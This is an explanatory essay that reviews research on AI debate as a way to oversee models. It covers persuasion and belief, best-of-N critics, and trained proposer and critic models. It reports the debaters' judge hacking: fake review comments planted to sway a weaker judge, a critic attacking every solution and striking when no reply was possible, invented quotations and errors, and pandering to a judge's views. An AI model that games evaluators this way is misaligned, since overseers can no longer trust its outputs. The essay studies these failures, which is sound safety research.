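If honest argument has a natural advantage, debaters might be more persuasive when they argue for what they believe than when they argue against it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) looked for this difference in GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The experiment began with 300 subjective questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim to have more certifications than they do. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The experiment kept only the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. Every model debated every other, arguing for both positions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

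The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their results against each other. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it tended to prefer the ones that went against what the model that wrote them believed, rating them clearer and more relevant.

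Carro and colleagues take the ratings as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, which might explain why those arguments looked better in isolation. Another possible explanation is that the judge favored views it already held. In debates where both sides argued at the same time, it reached the same verdict on a given question 84.5 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. Models trained on similar data probably share many opinions, so a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too, and could win more debates with weaker arguments.

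The study measured belief, not truth, because its questions had no agreed answers. Even if believing a position makes a model more persuasive, it would help a mistaken model as much as one that is right. In self-play, the copy defending a shared mistake would have the advantage, because its opponent would be arguing for the truth against its own belief.

The researchers also let models choose which side to defend. When they described a judge who disagreed with the model's belief, the models often switched to the judge's side. Without a description of the judge, they rarely argued against their own belief. A debater indifferent to truth would make the same choice, because it would weigh any advantage of arguing sincerely against the advantage of telling the judge what they already think. The models often sided with the judge even though nobody had trained them on debate rewards. Debate training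 that assigns sides at random could also reduce the advantage of sincerity, because it rewards a model for becoming equally convincing on both sides.

### Imitating training by selecting samples

In best-of-N sampling, researchers generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which imitates part of reinforcement learning without changing any weights. The research group Arcadia Alignment used this method in 2026 to study what happens as a proposer and a critic each try harder to win.

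For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as judge and gave the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n of its solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and submitted the one the judge liked best. If r is a solution's rank among N solutions, with N the highest, the chance of selecting it is

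(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n equal to 10, the proposer presents the judge's favourite 18 percent of the time, up from 2 percent with random choice. Raising n makes the proposer more likely to present a solution the judge rates highly. The critic likewise selects the critique that most lowers the judge's confidence in the solution.

An example with invented scores shows how a critic can prevent judge hacking.

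| Solution | Judge's score without a critique | After a typical critique | After the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but polished | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A proposer that selects only for the judge's approval submits the wrong solution, but with a typical critique it submits the correct one. The most damaging critique lowers both solutions' scores but doesn't change which is higher, so the proposer submits the same solution when the critic tries harder.

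The experiments used 28 problems that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong, drawn from programming tasks, abstract puzzles and proofs in Lean. On the programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming tasks and the proofs, where the win rate fell and accuracy rose. A rebuttal helped further on the programming tasks and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. For the proofs, giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

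Selecting the most damaging critiques did not measurably improve accuracy on average. Arcadia Alignment considers this result inconclusive because the estimates become noisier as the critic becomes more selective, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. A more selective critic did seem to help on five of the ten programming tasks, usually by finding an input on which the solution failed.

In one of those tasks, the program must give the expected number of steps for a walker that starts at the centre of a star-shaped network and moves at random until it has visited every point. The proposer's formula was wrong. In a weak critique, the critic tried the case of a centre with one point on either side and calculated 6 steps, which matched the formula. The judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being correct. In a stronger critique of the same solution, the critic said the answer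 for that case was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes another 4 steps on average. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. A judge who rewards this critique rewards the critic for stating a number confidently, and a critic could learn to do the same against a correct formula.

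### How much of the work the contest does

In both the best-of-N study and Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge benefited from a second look at the solution, while further competition added little. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post supports this. It separated the effect of averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques from the effect of keeping only the most damaging one. Averaging helped a great deal, but selecting the most damaging critique made little difference except on programming tasks that also had rebuttals. For these models and problems, the critic's incentive to win explains little of the improvement, much of which came from the critic's ability to spot errors and from asking for more than one critique.

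That counts against the simplest version of the idea that competition produces truth, but not against Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that rewards for winning make advocates search harder. Arcadia Alignment's critics searched because they were prompted to attack, and they were already capable enough to find many of the errors. On harder problems that require skills the model doesn't yet have, rewarding the critic for winning might teach it those skills.

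Best-of-N sampling also treats each problem separately, so it can't reveal a trick that a proposer would learn on one problem and reuse on thousands of others. The proposer in these experiments chose from 50 solutions it could already write. In training, it would have many more chances to find what a fixed critic misses, as the Go adversary did against a frozen KataGo.

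## Experiments with debaters trained to win

Unlike prompting, training experiments can test whether a judge stays reliable after a model has practised on it thousands of times.

### Trained debaters on assigned sides

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The first clear gain came a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. They assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

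At each of the debater's turns, the researchers generated two speeches and continued the debate from each one to the end. They then adjusted the model's weights towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The trained model won 82.5 percent of its debates against the version it started from. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, although the reward depended only on the judge's confidence.

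The researchers also trained consultants for comparison. Before retraining, the GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72 percent of the time, so the researchers first trained it on human verdicts to make it agree less often. The consultant's success rate with the retrained judge rose from 36 to 50 percent during training, but the judge got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

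The debater defended the wrong answer half the time, so a growing preference for true answers can't explain the judge's improvement. Instead, the debater learnt a way of arguing that happens to help the correct side more. By the end of training, it quoted almost twice as many words from the story, and a story usually contains more support for the right answer. The consultant quoted less as training went on, and 98 percent of what it quoted in its second speech repeated its first.

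The debater's methods also worked on a judge that was not used in its training. Across checkpoints, its win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learnt the quirks of the training judge.

Refutation added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right 68 percent of the time after hearing a single consultant and 77 percent after a debate. But it was right 75 percent of the time when it read two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's argument. It did just as well with one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a judge benefits from hearing both sides, but provides little evidence on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

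### A critic that learnt to attack everything

If the proposer can choose its answer, researchers can also measure whether training makes its answers more accurate. In 2026, one group trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The Qwen model both proposed and criticised solutions, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B acted as judge. In the short version, the debate ended after the critic replied to the solution. In the long version, the proposer then answered the critic, and the critic replied a final time.

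Debate training with this judge made the proposer more accurate than training it alone on the judge's verdicts did, but less accurate than rewarding it directly for correct answers did. But after about 50 training steps of the long version, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learnt to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof. In the long version, it also learnt to agree with the proposer at first and attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Another copy of the Qwen model, acting as a stronger judge, was slower to accept these attacks.

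The researchers blame two features of the game: the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution but not for being honest, and it speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

The researchers also advise caution about the gain in accuracy. The published comparison comes from one random seed, and they had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the proposer trained alone. The instructions also told the debaters to seek the truth, and the researchers had not yet tried debate without that instruction. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and suspect this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words).

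It may seem odd that a proposer can improve while its judge deteriorates. The explanation lies in how training uses the reward. In the Qwen experiment, the model attempts each problem eight times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the average of the eight. Suppose a fraction p of its solutions are correct, and the judge accepts correct solutions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b, so a correct solution beats the average by

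a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b).

For a given p, only the difference between a and b matters. The following invented numbers assume that 80 percent of solutions are correct.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to attack everything | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 86% |
| Afterwards | 40% | 5% | 35 points | 51% |

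In the second row, the judge is right only about half the time, but training still pushes the proposer weakly towards correct answers. The push disappears if the critic can get every solution rejected, because a and b are then both zero. It also disappears if the proposer can get every solution accepted.

### Google DeepMind's comparison

Kenton and colleagues published a fuller comparison in August 2026. Their debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems on its own. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

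Alice competed with Bob for shares of the judge's votes, and the researchers compared this arrangement with two others in which she trained alone.

| How Alice trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Against Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alone, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 percent, of the gap between the judge and the answer key.

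When Alice trained alone before the judge, her accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. When she trained against Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak for the rest of training. Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself, because a developer working on questions without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so needs a method whose accuracy is still high when training stops.

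Alice, working without Bob, learnt to include made-up review comments in her solutions, as if the judge or Bob had written them. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one of these problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, one at a time through the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice reasoned that each of the first seven letters is either typed or still waiting, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. She padded the solution with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge accepted it.

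Alice had assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch, but the secretary might have typed it already, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. A critic could have pointed out this mistake in one sentence. If k of the first seven letters are still waiting, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places among them or be finished already, so there are k + 2 possible orders. Summing over every possible set of waiting letters gives 704.

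Bob made objections of this kind. For example, in a problem about the smallest possible value of a product, Alice found a lower limit for one of the quantities and assumed the quantity could reach it. Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers would produce that limit. The judge worked through the algebra and voted for him.

Tricks that fool a judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. Alice's gains in reward from the judge carried over to new problems better than her gains in reward from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many problems, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some of them.

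### How well the judge held up

To measure judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the answer key. It is 1 if the verdicts are always right, 0 if they are unrelated to the truth and −1 if they are always wrong. If q is the share of solutions that the judge accepts, the coefficient can be written as

MCC = (a − b) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))].

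It therefore depends on a − b, the same difference from which Alice learns to be right. In the invented example above, it falls from 0.58 to 0.30. In the real experiment, it fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer when she trained against Bob.

The evidence comes from only eight runs: three with Alice alone, four with Bob and one with the answer key. The four debate runs differed in Bob's word limit or prompt. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate produced the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

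Bob's arguments may not explain all of the delay in judge hacking either. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A model that learns more slowly also takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses.

### Limits on the critic

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob also exploited the judge. His critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge rated longer critiques as better. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed, as one would expect once the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike.

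They therefore limited Bob's critiques, but not his private reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted some of his reward if he went over. With 150 words, Bob adapted again by using bold type and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy held steady. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still described preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

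The word limit has a drawback, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. The limit also means the good result came from a game that people had adjusted until it worked. Developers could make part of that adjustment without an answer key, because a critic that wins almost every debate suggests a problem with the game unless almost every solution is wrong. But even if the critic wins half the time, the limit could still be too short for the most important objections, and a developer without known answers might never find out.

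### Weaker judges, rebuttals and draws

Another experiment used a much weaker judge, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and a limit of fewer than 50 words, so that it would have had trouble solving the problems itself. Alice hacked this judge very quickly when she trained alone. Adding Bob slowed the decline in her accuracy, and letting Alice reply to Bob slowed it further. With the reply, she was nearly as accurate as she had been against Bob with the normal judge. The extra turn did not help the normal judge, apparently because its performance was already holding up.

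This is some evidence for the 2018 proposal, in which a longer exchange should help a judge who can't settle the question alone. The exchanges were less encouraging, because in the two-turn game Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. He kept doing this when Alice could reply, and she answered with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without her reply.

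In other preliminary trials, the researchers allowed draws or replaced Bob with a critic that didn't learn. Neither change did better than training Alice alone, and some trials did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

That seems to conflict with the best-of-N study, in which choosing the most damaging critique added little. But that study couldn't show a proposer reusing a trick from one problem on others. A critic that keeps learning may be useful because it detects new tricks, even if its average critique doesn't improve.

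The researchers also tested competition without criticism. The judge compared two of Alice's solutions to the same problem, and only the one it preferred earned a reward. This was zero-sum, like debate, but neither side could criticize the other. Alice hacked the judge faster this way than when the judge assessed each solution separately. Competition alone did not protect the judge, which suggests that the protection in debate comes from Bob's criticism, or at least from its effect on how carefully the judge reads.

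### When the reward contradicts the instructions

Several trials gave debaters instructions that conflicted with the reward. In one of Bob's two prompts, his primary duty was "to the truth, not to winning at any cost". With this prompt, he often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did and behaved just as he did with the adversarial prompt.

The rewards discourage a debater from conceding, even when the opponent is right. Suppose Alice's solution is correct and she gets 90 percent of the votes if Bob concedes, which earns him 0.1. If he instead quibbles about the wording of the problem and lowers her share to 80 percent, he earns 0.2. Being honest therefore halves his reward, and nothing in the game makes up the difference.

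The researchers also told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the error. At first she obeyed, but clumsily, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With more training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as an Alice given ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than constructing a convincing mistake.

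Alice also started giving correct answers when she trained without Bob, so this result is less of a success for debate than it may seem. A judge that mostly rewarded correct solutions was enough to undo the instruction. Bob made a difference later, when the Alice trained without him began to exploit the judge's errors.

Finally, the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The reward discouraged him from defending wrong solutions, since he lost votes by defending Alice, but it encouraged him to attack correct ones. Training did not stop him from inventing arithmetic errors in Alice's work, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Even so, Alice's accuracy rose about as much as it did when Bob had normal instructions.

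The network that played both roles was therefore learning to solve problems correctly as Alice and to make up errors in correct solutions as Bob. This suggests that a debater seeks truth only when doing so wins the most votes. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that debate training gives a model a general commitment to honesty.

A prompt is also easier to override than a goal that earlier training has built into a model, and Kenton and colleagues leave the harder test, on a model with such a goal, for later work. Brown, Kirch and colleagues report less reassuring results. In their experiments, debate training was slow to undo instructions to answer wrongly, and slower when the debates were longer.

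### Whether only the proposer's role tracks truth

If Alice's answers become more accurate while Bob bluffs, perhaps the proposer's incentives favour truth and the critic's don't need to. Kenton and colleagues take roughly this view. They would keep only Alice's first answer at deployment, and they compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest case he can whatever the facts. They would consider the method to be working correctly even if Bob lies. This goal is more modest than the first hope of the 2018 paper, that both debaters would try to tell the truth at equilibrium.

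Whether Bob's lies are harmless depends on which solutions they damage. If a lie takes 20 percentage points off every solution's chance of acceptance, the gap between correct and wrong solutions (a − b) doesn't change, and Alice still learns to be right. If the lie hurts wrong solutions more, it even helps her learn. But suppose the correct solution to a problem is long and subtle, while a popular wrong one is short and tidy, and the judge accepts the correct one 60 percent of the time and the wrong one 40 percent. If Bob's fabricated objections take 30 points off the long solution and 5 off the short one, the judge will accept the correct solution 30 percent of the time and the wrong one 35 percent, so Alice will learn to give the wrong answer.

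This reversal is unlikely in contest mathematics, because a judge can recheck a calculation. In subjective domains, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely flattering or plausible one. Even in mathematics, an honest objection doesn't always settle the verdict, because the judge must decide whether Alice's final answer is right, and flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer. After Bob exposes a flaw, the judge may still have to solve the problem itself.

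Alice's incentive to be right also doesn't come from her role alone. Her accuracy held up less well when she trained in the same role without Bob, or against a critic that didn't learn. The truth appears in the proposer's answers, but keeping them accurate in these experiments also required a critic that learnt, a judge that checked and a word limit that people had chosen.

The judge may contribute more to correct verdicts than either debater. It went through the solutions step by step when Bob took part, but its assessments became short and superficial without him. In one published debate, Alice correctly solves a problem about logarithms, and Bob wrongly accuses her of misusing the rule for geometric sequences. The judge responds by checking the whole derivation and votes for Alice. If Bob helps mainly by keeping the judge from skimming, even a bad objection can lead to a correct verdict,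 but debate would help less on questions the judge cannot check. The weakened judge is a partial counterexample, since it gained most from an extra turn despite being least able to check the work itself.

Because Alice and Bob share weights, Alice's improvement could have another explanation. Practice at finding errors as Bob might teach the network to avoid them as Alice, in which case some of her improvement would come from practising mathematics in both roles and not from having an opponent. Kenton and colleagues worry about the opposite effect, that training for one role might interfere with the other. Training two separate networks would help to distinguish these possibilities, but would take twice the memory.

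Another trial suggests that rewarding Bob for honesty would not have been a simple fix. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. He learnt to classify her solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway. A well-informed and honest critic may therefore persuade the judge less often than one that exploits the judge's blind spots.

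### Testing for cycles with earlier and later opponents

Two debaters' win rate can stay steady whether or not they are still learning, so Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, in which a checkpoint of one debater faces earlier and later checkpoints of the other. They took checkpoints of the two debaters, Alice and Bob, from many points in a training run with a 100-word limit and matched each with opponents from 5 percent earlier and later in the run.

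If Alice is still improving, later versions of her should beat the same Bob more often. They did until about 40 percent of the way through training, when her accuracy also levelled off. Bob improved for roughly the first 25 percent of training. Beyond those points, neither showed consistent progress against the other, and the researchers saw no clear sign of cycling.

A slow cycle could be hard to detect this way. In the toy game with guarded and unguarded honesty, suppose the debaters never bluff and go from 60 to 70 percent unguarded honesty between two checkpoints. The newer version would beat the older one only 50.5 percent of the time. Chance could easily move the result of a 1,000-debate test by three percentage points, so the test couldn't reliably detect the drift, even though it leads towards the point where bluffing becomes advantageous.

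Matches between checkpoints so close together in training also can't show whether a debater has lost a skill it once had. Bob at the end of training might no longer be able to answer a trick that Alice used near the beginning, and only a match between those two checkpoints would reveal it.

Alice's steady accuracy is better evidence than the win rates that the debaters did not cycle between honesty and bluffing. Such a cycle should make her accuracy fall and recover, and the published curves show no obvious sign of this. Those curves average over several runs and over neighbouring training steps, which would hide short swings or swings at different times in different runs. But the researchers checked each debate run and found that the runs followed similar courses.

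Cross-play also doesn't test strategies that neither debater has tried. A newly trained adversary beat strong Go programs by exploiting this kind of gap. One such strategy is already known in debate, because a Bob free to write at length beat Alice on almost every problem. The debaters may have settled into stable strategies, but only under rules that forbid such long answers. Researchers could look for other strategies within the rules by training a new Bob against the final Alice, as Buhl and colleagues suggest.
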